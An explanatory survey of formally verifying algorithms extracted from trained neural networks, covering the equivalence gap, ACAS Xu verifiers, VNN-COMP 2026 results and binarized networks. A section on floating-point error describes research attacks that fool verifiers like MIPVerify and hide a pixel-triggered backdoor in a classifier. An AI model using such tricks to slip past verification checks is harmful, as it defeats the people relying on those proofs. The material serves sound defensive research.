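# Can Discrete Algorithms Recovered from Trained Neural Networks Be Formally Verified?

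## What has to be proved, and about what

A neural network is a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the network does well on example data. Nobody writes down how the trained network reaches its answers, and usually nobody knows. Formal verification means proving that a program does what its users require on every permitted input. It developed around code that people write by hand.

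Some trained networks approximate a discrete program. They track which of a few states applies, look up an item in a list, or pick the largest of several numbers. If someone can write that program down, it may be possible to prove properties of it and apply the conclusions to the network. Whether this works depends on exactly what the proof covers.

### Networks, specifications and proofs

*Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) treats a network as a graph of simple operations on real numbers. In a very small example, one node turns the input x into 2x + 1 and the next replaces negative values with zero, so the network computes max(0, 2x + 1). The 2 and the 1 are weights, and the max(0, ·) operation is called ReLU. Large networks have billions of weights, but these stay fixed after training, so the network is a fixed function. A network that chooses among several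 answers computes a score for each and selects the answer with the highest score.

A specification is a precise statement of what a system must do on a stated set of inputs. One example is "for every x up to 0.1, x + 1 is at most 1". This is false because x = 0.1 gives 1.1, and an input that violates a specification is called a counterexample. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) gives a more useful example, for a program that adds binary numbers. If both inputs are lists of zeros and ones, the output must also be a list of zeros and ones, and it must represent the sum of the two input numbers. The specification doesn't restrict how the program does the addition.

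Most tasks given to neural networks have no specification of this kind. Albarghouthi calls full correctness an unrealistic goal for recognising cats or translating English into Hindi, since nobody can define those tasks mathematically. In these cases, researchers verify partial properties, for instance that slightly brightening a photograph should not change its label. Addition, sorting and finding a maximum have complete definitions, so they are natural candidates for a complete proof.

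A test runs the system on a sample of inputs. Two 32-bit numbers can form 2^64 different pairs, about 1.8 × 10^19, and a machine checking a billion pairs a second would need about 585 years to check them all. A million successful random tests leave nearly all of those pairs unchecked. Ordinary software can also pass its tests and still be wrong. In *SWE-Proof*, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) wrote formal specifications for 500 real programming issues and found that about a quarter of the AI-written fixes that passed every hidden test still had counterexamples.

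When the set of inputs is finite and small, running the network on all of them is a proof, though it takes a lot of compute. Real-valued inputs can't all be tested, so a proof has to cover infinitely many points at once. A verifier is a program that tries to construct such a proof automatically. It is sound if it never certifies a false claim, and complete if it settles every query given enough time.

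### What interpretability recovers

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained network arrives at its outputs. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) describes the long-term aim of Anthropic's interpretability team as splitting models into interpretable components and explaining how they interact. In the best case, the result is a recovered program, a discrete algorithm that a researcher writes down after studying the weights or internal values. In large language models, the result is more often a simplified stand-in for part of the network. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) point out that many published interpretations describe the stand-in, and that researchers usually check its faithfulness (how closely it matches what the network computes) only on ordinary, undisturbed inputs.

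Many of the networks at issue are transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. A transformer reads a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a list of numbers for each position in the sequence. Some of its layers process each position separately. Others, called attention layers, move information between positions. For each position, an attention layer scores the positions it may read from, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and uses them to take a weighted average of the information at those positions.

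Softmax converts scores to weights by raising the constant e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Scores of 10 and 0 become about 0.99995 and 0.00005, which is close to reading a single position. But softmax never gives a position a weight of exactly zero, so the trained network's soft attention always mixes in a little of every other position. A program with the instruction "copy the matching item" instead describes hard attention, which reads only the best match.

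### The two-step argument

Call the network N, the recovered program P, the set of inputs D and the specification S. The argument that would carry a proof from the program to the network runs as follows:

1. On every input in D, N gives the same answer as P.
2. On every input in D, P's answer meets S.

It follows that N's answer meets S on every input in D. This holds only if both statements cover the same D and S concerns only what "the same answer" preserves. If N and P always agree on the winning answer but produce different scores, proving a specification about P's confidence does not prove it for N.

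Proving that P meets S is ordinary software verification, where progress has been quick. Bursuc and colleagues gave off-the-shelf language models only formal specifications and asked for programs with machine-checked proofs. In September 2025 the success rates were 82% in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean, three languages for verified programming. Much of the difficulty is now in writing the specification. When Ma and colleagues supplied a correct one, a model resolved 95% of issues, up from 85%, but only 56% of the specifications it wrote itself passed an audit. A specification for addition or a maximum takes only a few lines, so this difficulty hardly matters here.

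Proving that N agrees with P is a separate task. Until that is done, there is an equivalence gap, the unproved step between "the recovered program is correct" and "the network is correct". Ma and colleagues face a similar gap in ordinary code. Their proofs cover a copy of each fix written in the verifier's own language, but the software runs in Python, so they list the equivalence of the two as an assumption of their guarantee. To support it, they run both versions on at least 100,000 generated inputs and audit the correspondence operation by operation. The audit is feasible because both versions are programs with matching steps, whereas a network that adds numbers performs many multiplications, none of them labeled as the carry step.

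In *Revisiting Differential Verification*, Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024) proved that deciding whether two ReLU networks give the same top answer throughout a region of inputs is coNP-complete, so no known method avoids exponential running time on the worst instances. Deciding whether all their scores stay within a fixed tolerance of each other is equally hard. Replacing one of the networks with a program does not make the problem easier in general. If the program always gives the same answer, we still have to decide whether the network always gives that answer, which is already a hard verification problem.

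Those results concern arbitrary networks, though. If N works like P internally, a proof might follow the structure of P and check N piece by piece. This is why there is hope that interpretability could let verification use less computation.

### The proposal to extract and verify

The question comes from a plan for AI safety that Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and Steve Omohundro, of Beneficial AI Research, proposed in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023). They would use neural networks to learn algorithms but mostly not deploy the networks themselves. AI-driven interpretability tools would convert each learned algorithm into ordinary code, and a machine-checked proof would show that the code meets a specification under human control. Secure hardware would refuse to run any code that lacked a proof.

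Tegmark and Omohundro's main reason is that neural networks get their power from being differentiable, not from being inscrutable. Searching all possible Python programs for one that performs well is a hopelessly large combinatorial problem, whereas a network's performance varies smoothly with its weights, so calculus shows which small change will improve it. Once trained, a network is just one way of organising a parallel computation, and they expect conventional code that computes the same function to run as efficiently.

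They also rely on the fact that a proof can be very hard to find but easy to check. The checker for one established proof system takes about 300 lines of Python, so people could accept a proof from an AI they neither understand nor trust. Testing doesn't give this assurance, because it can reveal problems but can't show that there are none.

Tegmark and Omohundro consider asking the AI to write the code itself, but they worry that turning all of its own tacit knowledge into code may take human-level general intelligence, by which time it could be too late. They propose instead that a second AI read the first one's weights. They say trustworthiness can be guaranteed if interpretability tools can convert what a network has learned into verified code. They support this by citing the pace of the field and the finding that language models contain recurring circuits and sometimes split into modules.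 This is evidence that partial extraction is possible, but it is still an assumption that the extracted code can replicate the network's function exactly, with nothing of value left behind in the weights.

They want to run the program P in place of the network N, so they can tolerate differences between the two. P would still meet its specification, and they would lose only what N does well and P does not. Anyone who keeps running N needs the two to match, because P's correctness guarantees nothing about a network that behaves differently.

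Since 2023, the verification half of the plan has advanced more than the extraction half. Language models can already write a large share of the programs in a benchmark by Bursuc, Tegmark and colleagues and prove them correct. Lindsey, however, reports that Anthropic's team has shifted its focus from fully understanding a model's mechanisms to work likely to help safety within 6 to 18 months. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) notes that methods for proving things about networks from their internal structure still operate on small models.

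### How close is close enough

The two-step argument only requires N and P to give the same answer, not to match in every number. The tolerable error depends on the margin, which is the top answer's score minus the runner-up's.

Suppose that on some input every score of N is within e of the corresponding score of P, and that P's top answer leads every other answer by more than 2e. Then N and P give the same answer. Let t be P's top answer and j any other answer. N's score for t is at least P's score for t minus e. Because t leads j by more than 2e in P, that is more than P's score for j plus e, which is at least N's score for j. So t is also N's top answer.

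Suppose P gives three answers the scores 5.0, 3.0 and 1.0, a margin of 2.0. If e is 0.8, then 2e is 1.6 and the condition holds. In the worst case, the network scores the top answer 4.2 and the runner-up 3.8, so the top answer still wins. If e is 1.2, then 2e is 2.4 and the condition fails. The network could now score the top answer 3.8 and the runner-up 4.2, choosing the wrong answer even though both scores are within tolerance. It may still choose the right answer, but this is no longer guaranteed. Teuber and colleagues report that some pairs of networks have scores that stay within a fixed tolerance of each other over a whole region but still disagree about the top answer somewhere in it.

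A discrete program often returns an answer without scores. One can then score the right answer 1 and all others 0, so the margin is 1 and e must be below 0.5. The same threshold applies inside a network that stores a bit as a number near 0 or 1, because rounding recovers the bit as long as the error is below 0.5.

In practice, the hard part is establishing e. The bound has to hold on every input in D, and the largest discrepancy in a sample only shows that e is at least that big. Errors can also grow as they pass through a network, so a proof has to establish whether each step magnifies or shrinks them. If each step magnifies an existing error by a factor of 1.5, a deviation of 0.01 reaches 0.38 after nine steps and 0.58 after ten, when the bit may flip. If each step shrinks the error, the same deviation is harmless however long the input is.

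### Three ways to be discrete

Some networks are discrete by construction. Their designers either restrict internal values to a finite set, such as −1 and +1, or compile the weights from a program. If the construction is exact, e is zero and there is no equivalence gap, although such a network may be more limited in what it can learn.

Others become near-discrete through ordinary training. A value that would be 0 or 1 in a program may be 0.003 or 0.998 in the network, and nothing in the architecture guarantees that it will stay that close on untested inputs. MIPS, a method that extracts state machines from recurrent networks, starts from values like these. The margin lemma is needed for such networks.

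Discreteness can also come from rounding a network after training, which engineers do routinely to save memory. The rounded network is exactly discrete, but it is a different function from the original. *CEG4N* (2022), on a method for rounding networks, treats "the original and the rounded network always give the same top answer" as a claim that needs its own verification. Someone who deploys the rounded network can prove things about it directly, but someone who rounds only to make the analysis easier and then deploys the original still has to show that the results hold for the original.

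### Which inputs, and how many failures

A local guarantee covers inputs near given points, such as all images that differ only slightly from one photograph. A global guarantee covers a whole input space or distribution. Teuber and colleagues observe that earlier proofs of equivalence between networks were local, and that certifying a small ball around a data point is not necessarily meaningful. Global agreement, however, can be too broad a requirement. Albarghouthi notes that two image classifiers are very unlikely to agree on every possible input, and that most of these inputs are meaningless noise.

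Teuber and colleagues avoid this problem by requiring agreement only where the original network is confident. A softmax confidence of at least 90% implies that the top score exceeds every other by at least ln 9, about 2.2. The margin lemma also holds with N and P exchanged, so any second network whose scores stay within 1.09 of the first must agree with it on all such inputs. Algorithmic tasks rarely need this restriction. In addition, for example, every pair of binary numbers is a valid input, so it is natural to ask for a global guarantee.

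Guarantees also differ in how many failures they permit. A worst-case guarantee permits none in D. An average-case guarantee limits how often failures occur when inputs come from a stated distribution. An adder that errs on one pair in a million is wrong on some 18 trillion pairs of 32-bit numbers. It fails a worst-case specification over all those pairs but still satisfies "at least 99.99% accurate on random pairs". An average-case claim can be proved even if the network is only known to match the program on some inputs. If P is always right and the condition of the margin lemma provably holds on 97% of inputs, then N is at least 97% accurate.

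Winer (2026), in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, describes a more ambitious average-case programme at the Alignment Research Center. Its researchers hope to estimate the probability of a catastrophic failure from the structure a model has learned, even when no sample has shown such a failure. That estimate may be enough when inputs arrive more or less at random. But it would not guarantee how the model behaves on any particular input, so it is a weak defence against an opponent who picks the input, which is the situation Tegmark and Omohundro wanted proofs for.

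## Aircraft collision-avoidance networks and general-purpose verifiers

General-purpose verifiers do not need an explanation of how a network reaches its answers. To show that interpretability makes verification easier, researchers would have to do better with it than these tools already do without it. The tools have been tested for almost a decade on a family of small networks from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft.

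### From a lookup table to 45 networks

ACAS Xu began as a lookup table that maps sensor readings to advice for the aircraft. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) explain in *Reluplex* that the table needed more than 2 GB, a concern for certified avionics hardware, so developers explored neural networks as a replacement. An array of 45 networks can replace the table and needs less than 3 MB.

Each network receives five numbers: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), the angle to it, its heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. Two more quantities, the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation and the previous advisory, determine which of the 45 networks runs. Each network has six hidden layers with 300 ReLUs in total and computes a score for each of five advisories: "clear of conflict", a weak turn left or right at 1.5 degrees a second, or a strong turn left or right at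 3 degrees a second. The advisory with the lowest score is chosen.

So a discrete program, the table, existed before the networks. Katz and colleagues did not try to prove that the networks agree with it. Exact agreement was not obviously desirable, since a network varies smoothly between the table's entries and can sometimes outperform the table. Instead, they wrote ten separate properties. One requires that the network never advise "clear of conflict" when the intruder is directly ahead. Earlier certification work had relied on testing with 1.5 million simulated encounters.

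Their verifier, Reluplex, searches for a counterexample, and if it can show that none exists, the property holds. It builds on the simplex method, a standard algorithm for solving systems of linear inequalities. Simplex can't handle a ReLU directly, because a ReLU follows one linear rule for positive inputs and another for negative ones. Reluplex therefore gives each ReLU two variables, one for its input and one for its output, and temporarily allows them to violate the ReLU's rule. It then repairs these violations one at a time. Reluplex splits the problem into two cases only when the same ReLU has needed five repairs. In one case the ReLU is active (its input is positive and passes through unchanged), and in the other it is inactive (its output is zero).

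Reluplex solved all eight simple queries, each within 93 seconds, under a limit of four hours per query. The best of the existing solvers, the commercial optimiser Gurobi, solved three. The ten real properties took much longer. Reluplex proved the one about an intruder directly ahead for 42 networks, averaging about 11 minutes each. Another property limits the "clear of conflict" score when the intruder is distant and much slower. Reluplex proved it for 41 networks in a total of about 110 hours and timed out on the remaining four. One property of a single network took 50 hours, and another never finished.

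Some of the properties did not hold. Reluplex found that 35 networks violated a rule that "clear of conflict" should never be the worst-scoring advice for a distant, slow intruder. The developers considered the rule too strict and accepted the violations, because the networks strongly favour repeating their previous advice. Another counterexample was an input for which a network's output differed from the lookup table, and the plan was to retrain that network.

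### Hard even when the program is known

Long running times are unsurprising because Katz and colleagues proved that deciding whether a ReLU network has an input that violates a given property is NP-complete. Known methods therefore take exponential time in the worst case, as they do for deciding whether two networks agree.

Their proof turns a logic puzzle into a network. Take a formula made of clauses such as "a or b or not c", where each letter is true (1) or false (0), and ask whether some assignment makes every clause true. This problem, 3-SAT, is a standard example of an NP-complete problem. For a clause whose three parts have the values q1, q2 and q3, a network can compute

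1 − ReLU(1 − q1 − q2 − q3),

which is 1 if at least one part is true and 0 if none is. To get "not c", it computes 1 − c. A final node adds up the clauses, and its total equals the number of clauses exactly when all of them are true.

The network's inputs are real numbers, so the conditions must also rule out values between 0 and 1. Requiring x − ReLU(2x − 1) to equal 0 does this, because the expression is 0 at x = 0 and x = 1 and positive everywhere in between. The expression printed in *Reluplex* for this purpose also allows x = 0.5, but the error is easy to fix and the result still holds. Finding an input that meets all these conditions amounts to solving the puzzle.

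This matters for recovered programs because the network in the proof is already a short, readable discrete program. Reading it doesn't help, since the hard part is working out what it does on all its inputs. A recovered program makes verification easier only if it is easy to reason about. Programs for addition or taking a maximum are, but not every discrete program is.

### How current verifiers work

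Most leading verifiers start by bounding the network's values. Given a range for each input, they compute a range guaranteed to contain each value in the first layer, then the second, and so on to the output. If everything in the output range meets the specification, the property is proved.

The simplest version is interval arithmetic, which keeps only a lowest and a highest value for each quantity. It is fast, but it does not record how quantities depend on each other. For example, if x lies between 0 and 1 and a network computes ReLU(x) − x, the answer is always 0. Interval arithmetic bounds ReLU(x) and x separately, each by [0, 1], and subtracting one range from the other gives [−1, 1].

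Linear bounds avoid this problem by keeping each quantity between two linear expressions in the inputs. In the example, x is never negative, so ReLU(x) equals x and the difference is x − x = 0. When a ReLU's input can have either sign, its graph is bent, and straight lines can only approximate it. For x between −1 and 1, the lowest valid line above the graph is (x + 1)/2. Any line sx with a slope s between 0 and 1 is a valid lower bound, and the choice of s affects how tight the final bound is.

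A slightly larger network takes x between −1 and 1 and outputs ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) − x, which is again always 0. Interval arithmetic returns [−2, 2]. A linear upper bound replaces ReLU(x) with (x + 1)/2 and ReLU(−x) with −sx, where s is between 0 and 1, which gives 1/2 + (s − 1/2)x. This can reach 1 if s is 0 or 1, but it is exactly 1/2 if s = 1/2. The lower bound works the same way, so the best linear bounds give [−1/2, 1/2]. They are tight enough to prove that the output is at most 0.6, but not that it is at most 0.1, although both are true.

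To prove the tighter claim, the verifier splits on the sign of x. If x is at least 0, the first ReLU is active and the second inactive, and the output is x − 0 − x = 0. If x is at most 0, the output is 0 − (−x) − x = 0. The bounds are now exact in both cases. This procedure, called branch and bound, computes bounds, stops if they suffice, and otherwise picks an undecided ReLU, creates the two cases and repeats. With 300 undecided ReLUs there could be 2^300 cases, but in practice each split also narrows other ranges and fixes other ReLUs. Katz and colleagues often found that splitting on about a tenth of the ReLUs in an ACAS Xu network fixed all the rest.

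*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) includes the developers' description of α,β-CROWN, the strongest current tool. The tool tunes the free parameters of its linear bounds, such as the slope s above, by gradient ascent (the α part), and builds the conditions from each split directly into the bound calculation (the β part). Both steps run on graphics processors. For networks with few inputs, such as ACAS Xu, some tools also cut the input ranges into smaller boxes, which tightens every bound at once. Before attempting a proof, many tools search for a counterexample by following the network's gradient towards a violation.

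A proof takes more work when the margin is narrow, because loose bounds are no longer enough and the verifier has to split the problem into cases. It also takes more work when the input region is larger. At one ACAS Xu input point, Reluplex needed 6 seconds to prove that the advice stays the same when each input value changes by up to 0.01, and about four hours when the permitted change was 0.1.

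### What the tools could prove in 2026

VNN-COMP is an annual competition in which the organisers run verifiers on equal-cost machines with a time limit for each query. A correct answer earns 10 points and an incorrect one loses 150. In July 2026, α,β-CROWN came first. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 queries in the main track, 1,982 with proofs and 1,182 with counterexamples. Vibecheck came second, settling 3,108. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built Vibecheck in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code.

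ACAS Xu is now an easy benchmark. It has 186 queries with a limit of 116 seconds each, and three tools settled all of them. PyRAT, which came third overall, needed between one and three seconds for each of the first 45. The speedup since 2017 comes from better hardware as well as better algorithms.

Splitting seems to matter a great deal. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal entrant, searches for counterexamples and computes linear bounds but never splits. It produced 544 proofs, just over a quarter of the winner's total, although it also ran without a graphics processor.

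The table gives results for α,β-CROWN on some of the benchmarks that Ladner and colleagues describe.

| Networks | Parameters | What has to hold | Proved | Refuted | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Rules about advice over ranges of flight states | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Boolean formulas written as networks | 100 to 35,000 | No assignment satisfies the formula | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Safety certificates for controllers | 1,000 to 4,000 | Safety conditions throughout a bounded state space | 6 | 6 | 0 |
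| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | Same label after small changes to chosen pixels | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | Same label near a given image | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Same label near a given image | 123 | 0 | 77 |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The VGG16 network is about 2,000 times larger than the transformers, yet α,β-CROWN proved every query about it. Some of those queries allow only a single pixel to change, which can leave most of the network's ReLUs fixed. Discrete weights didn't guarantee success either. No tool proved any of the 45 queries about binarized traffic-sign networks, though α,β-CROWN refuted 36 of them.

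Transformers are harder to bound because attention multiplies quantities that both depend on the input, and softmax adds more curves for the linear bounds to enclose. The competition's vision transformers have only two or three layers with three attention heads. Their designers also replaced the usual normalisation step with one that is easier to verify. In each query, every pixel can change by up to 1/255, and the tool has 100 seconds. The designers had already removed images that a basic verifier could handle, so α,β-CROWN could certify a larger share of ordinary images than 123 out of 200.

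Another tool, Act, returned "proved" on all 200 of these queries. Those results may be correct, but the benchmark's designers had also removed nearly all images with known counterexamples, and warn that it may therefore fail to expose unsound tools. Act incurred penalties on other benchmarks, so 123 is the safer figure.

The one benchmark about language verifies only a two-layer classifier. A separate language model turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, which the classifier reads. Each query covers a box around the lists for several rewordings of one sentence. The proof does not cover the language model, and nothing guarantees that every harmless rewording falls inside the box.

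Most of the image results are local guarantees, as is common in this field. The controller certificates cover a whole bounded state space, but the controllers have between two and six inputs. The ACAS Xu properties lie in between, covering large regions of flight states without specifying the right advice everywhere. Katz and colleagues also tried to prove a global form of robustness by placing two copies of a network side by side and requiring similar outputs for any two nearby inputs. This doubles the number of ReLUs and removes the restriction to a small region, and they succeeded only on small networks.

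The 2026 competition introduced a specification format that can describe several networks at once. A user who can write a recovered program as a second network can therefore state in a standard form that the two networks always give the same answer, then run a verifier that supports the format. The verifier would still have to prove this, and none of the results above suggests it could do so for a large transformer.

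The verifiers' answers may also be wrong. The organisers penalised NeuralSAT, which came fourth, for 94 answers, and α,β-CROWN for one. These penalties include missing or invalid counterexamples, so they are not all for false proofs. But false proofs are hard to catch. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network, whereas the organisers can refute a claim that no violation exists only if another tool finds a violation or they already know the answer. Tegmark and Omohundro wanted proofs that a tiny checker could confirm. VNN-COMP does not yet require such proofs, though Ladner and colleagues list them as a longer-term goal.

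### The network that runs uses rounded numbers

Even a correct proof of this kind usually applies to a network that computes with exact real numbers. Actual networks use floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits. The computer rounds after nearly every operation, so the order of operations can change the result. In 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, 2^54 + 1 rounds to 2^54, so (2^54 + 1) - 2^54 gives 0, while (2^54 - 2^54) + 1 gives the correct answer, 1.

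Rounding can break a property that holds in exact arithmetic. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of SoftSign, the function x/(1 + |x|), which some networks use in place of functions that take more computation. In exact arithmetic, SoftSign never decreases as x grows, but in 32-bit arithmetic its value falls from 0.9375 at x = 15 to 0.93749994 at about x = 15.000003. A proof that the mathematical function is non-decreasing therefore does not hold for the 32-bit code.

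*Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack that exploits this weakness in MIPVerify, a verifier that encodes a ReLU network as an optimisation problem and is complete in theory. The attack uses a small network with one input between 0 and 1 that puts some inputs in one class and some in the other. One node computes ω + 1 − ω for a very large ω. The deployed network adds the terms in an order that gives 1, but MIPVerify's solver may lose the 1 to rounding, which makes the whole input range appear to belong to a single class.

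Zombori and colleagues tested 17 values of ω, from 2^54 to 2^70, with 500 settings of another weight for each value, using three solvers. MIPVerify failed to find the second class every time. Such large weights are easy to spot, so the researchers also spread ω across 20 or 50 layers as a product of ordinary-looking weights. For the smallest ω, MIPVerify missed the second class with all three solvers in between 92% and 99% of these disguised networks, and for larger values it did so in all of them. The researchers then used the same trick to give an image classifier a backdoor that a slightly bright pixel in the top left corner switches on. Small random changes to the weights defend against this attack, but the researchers expected other attacks to be possible.

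An attacker doesn't need to design the network. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) attacked networks they had trained for robustness on handwritten digits and small photographs. They began with an image that MIPVerify certified and dimmed it until the certificate only just held. They then found the image in the permitted region with the smallest margin, and made random changes of up to 0.0000002 to patches of its pixels until the running network gave a different label. They considered five PyTorch methods for computing a convolution, the main operation in image networks. Each rounds differently, so each needed its own adversarial images.

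Jia and Rinard proved that if a continuous network classifies some input robustly but doesn't put every input in the same class, then there are certified inputs with arbitrarily small worst-case margins. The dimming step works because some of these margins must be smaller than the rounding error.

That argument relies on being able to move continuously from one input to another. Many algorithmic tasks don't allow this, because their inputs are bits or tokens with nothing in between. If there are finitely many valid inputs and the network answers all of them correctly without ties, the smallest margin is above zero and may be far larger than any rounding error. The argument is therefore weaker against a near-discrete network for addition than against an image classifier.

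More careful arithmetic inside the verifier would solve only part of the problem. An attacker can build a network that behaves well in exact arithmetic but swaps its two classes in one particular deployment, for instance on hardware that adds the same numbers in a different order. A sound verifier would correctly certify the network in exact arithmetic, but the deployed network would still misbehave, so the proof has to cover the arithmetic used in deployment.

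### Closing the gap, and what it costs

One remedy is to bound the rounding error and include it in the proof. *TAO* (2025) contains a derivation of the standard worst-case bound. Let u be the largest relative error of a single operation, which is 2^−24 in 32-bit arithmetic. If a computer adds n numbers one after another, the error in the total is at most

(n − 1)u / (1 − (n − 1)u)

times the sum of the numbers' absolute values. For 50 numbers no larger than 1, roughly one node's worth in an ACAS Xu network, that comes to about 0.00015. The multiplications add a little more. The result can go straight into the tolerance e of the margin lemma, once the verifier has worked out how much later layers magnify it. For a network that stores bits, where the threshold is 0.5, an error of 0.00015 is harmless unless those layers magnify it thousands of times.

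A verifier that used the same formula would refuse to certify the network that fooled MIPVerify. In 64-bit arithmetic u is 2^−53, and with ω = 2^54 the absolute values of the three terms add up to about 2^55. The bound then permits an error of about 8 in a sum whose true value is 1. The bound doesn't depend on the order of the terms, so it covers different deployments as long as they add the terms one by one. Some fast convolution methods rearrange the calculation more thoroughly. Jia and Rinard thought that existing error-tracking techniques should extend to these methods, but left open how well they would work.

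This widens the bounds, so some inputs with small margins lose their certificates, including the ones that Jia and Rinard exploited. Doing the verifier's own calculations in exact arithmetic would make it at least ten times slower, according to Katz and colleagues, who chose floating point for Reluplex and acknowledged that they couldn't guarantee soundness. Exact arithmetic would have made the proof rigorous, but the proof would still have been about the real-number network.

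PyRAT can account for floating-point error when it runs on a CPU. It entered the 2026 competition on a machine with a GPU, so we can't use its result there to measure how this protection affects performance. The competition checks counterexamples by running the network in one fixed software environment. If the input meets the specification exactly but the output falls short of a violation by at most 0.0001, the tool still earns its points, but the organisers don't count that answer as evidence against another tool that reported a proof. Ladner and colleagues call the rule a compromise, since running the network in one fixed environment can't establish what happens on other machines.

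A more direct remedy is to verify the code itself. Manino and colleagues assembled 912 small C programs, from single mathematical functions to complete networks with up to 170,000 parameters, each with a property they already knew to be true or false. They ran eight leading software verifiers, which reason about floating-point operations as the program performs them. On average, the verifiers gave the correct verdict on 11% of the programs and an incorrect one on 3%, and left the rest undecided. The verifiers could not reliably handle more than one layer at a time. Supplying explicit code for functions such as the hyperbolic tangent made little difference.

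Software verifiers check the network's actual code, which is the right target, but they can handle very little of it. The tools in VNN-COMP handle far more by reasoning about an idealised network. The software verifiers' answers also aren't fully reliable, as the 3% figure shows, though Manino and colleagues found that these verifiers improved markedly between 2023 and 2024, after an earlier version of the benchmark came out.

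Jia and Rinard suggest another solution, which is to make the network compute with integers small enough not to overflow. Addition is then exact in every order, and different machines that follow the same integer operations get the same result. A proof about the network on paper therefore also applies to the network that runs.

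## Binarized and logic-gate networks

Binarized networks are more restricted than networks that use integer arithmetic, since each weight is −1 or +1 and each value passed between layers is a single bit. After training, logic-gate networks have no weights, only gates such as AND and XOR. Both kinds are exactly discrete, so they can be used to test whether discreteness alone makes proofs easier. Each network is already a program, so no one has to recover one from it, although it may have far too many parts for a person to follow.

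### A neuron that counts

A binarized neuron multiplies each input bit by its weight, adds the results and a constant called the bias, and outputs 1 if the total is at least 0. Suppose three inputs have weights +1, −1 and +1, and the bias is −1. The neuron outputs 1 when

x1 − x2 + x3 − 1 ≥ 0.

Adding 2 to both sides turns this into x1 + (1 − x2) + x3 ≥ 2. So the neuron outputs 1 exactly when at least two of the statements "x1 is 1", "x2 is 0" and "x3 is 1" are true. *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks* (Yang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) uses this neuron as an example, but every binarized neuron compares a count with a threshold in the same way.

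Trained networks usually rescale each sum by real-valued constants before comparing it with 0, which only moves the threshold. If the condition becomes x1 − x2 + x3 ≥ 0.7, the left side is still a whole number, so the threshold can be rounded up to 1. Narodytska, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues (2017), in *Verifying Properties of Binarized Deep Neural Networks*, used this rounding to remove the real numbers from their description of a network without changing its output. A proof then applies directly to software that stores the rounded thresholds. Software that still rescales in floating point could output a different bit, but only if a threshold is extremely close to a whole number.

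The next step is to write the neuron as clauses, like those in the 3-SAT puzzle. Call its output y. Six clauses describe it completely:

- y or not x1 or x2
- y or not x1 or not x3
- y or x2 or not x3
- not y or x1 or not x2
- not y or x1 or x3
- not y or not x2 or x3

The clauses that begin with "y" force the output to 1 when two of the statements are true, and those that begin with "not y" force it to 0 when two are false.

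Suppose we want to prove that the output y is 1 whenever x1 is 1 and x2 is 0. The verifier looks for a counterexample, which would need x1 = 1, x2 = 0 and y = 0. These values make the clause "y or not x1 or x2" false, so none exists and the property holds. For a whole network, the verifier combines the clauses from all the neurons and passes them to a SAT solver, a program that searches for values that make every clause true.

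Listing every combination quickly becomes impossible. A neuron with 100 inputs and a threshold of 50 would need about 2 × 10^29 clauses. Narodytska and colleagues avoided this with running counts. They introduced a variable r(i, j), meaning that at least j of the first i statements are true, and the rule

r(i, j) = r(i − 1, j) or (statement i and r(i − 1, j − 1)).

The same neuron then needs only about 5,000 extra variables.

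### What made binarized networks fast to verify

Narodytska and colleagues produced the first exact translation of a deep network into a Boolean formula. Their networks recognised handwritten digits and had four hidden blocks, with 200 neurons in the first and 100 in each of the others. They were 95.7% accurate on the standard MNIST digits and about 70% accurate on two harder sets, one with rotated digits and one with photographic backgrounds. The formulas averaged 1.4 million variables and 5 million clauses.

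The researchers tested local robustness, meaning that the label stays the same when each pixel changes by up to 1, 3 or 5 grey levels. They chose 200 correctly classified images from each set and allowed five minutes per image. For changes of up to one level, the SAT solver reached an answer for 180 of the standard images, taking 77 seconds on average. For the images with photographic backgrounds, it proved robustness for 138 at one level, 20 at three and 3 at five.

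This was slow for such small networks. In *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks*, Jia and Rinard (2020) acknowledged that verification had so far scaled even worse for binarized networks than for real-valued ones. They changed both the solver and how the networks were trained.

Their solver, MiniSatCS, handles counts directly. In the three-input example, suppose the output is 0 and x1 is 1. One of the three statements is already true, and a second would force the output to 1, so the solver can immediately set x2 to 1 and x3 to 0. It needs no clauses for the running counts. This made verification more than a hundred times faster than with an unmodified SAT solver.

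The changes to training mattered even more. Jia and Rinard allowed weights of 0, which remove a connection and leave the neuron with fewer inputs to count. It matters which layers the zeros are in. An existing method removed 81% of the weights in a small digit network but only 16% of those in its first layer. That layer was convolutional, meaning that it applied the same weights at many positions in the image, so each remaining weight complicated many neurons. Jia and Rinard's method removed 84% of the weights overall and at least 83% in every layer. Average solving time on 40 images fell from 756 seconds to 0.002 seconds. The 756-second average includes some images that reached the one-hour limit. Accuracy barely changed, from 97.59% to 97.35%.

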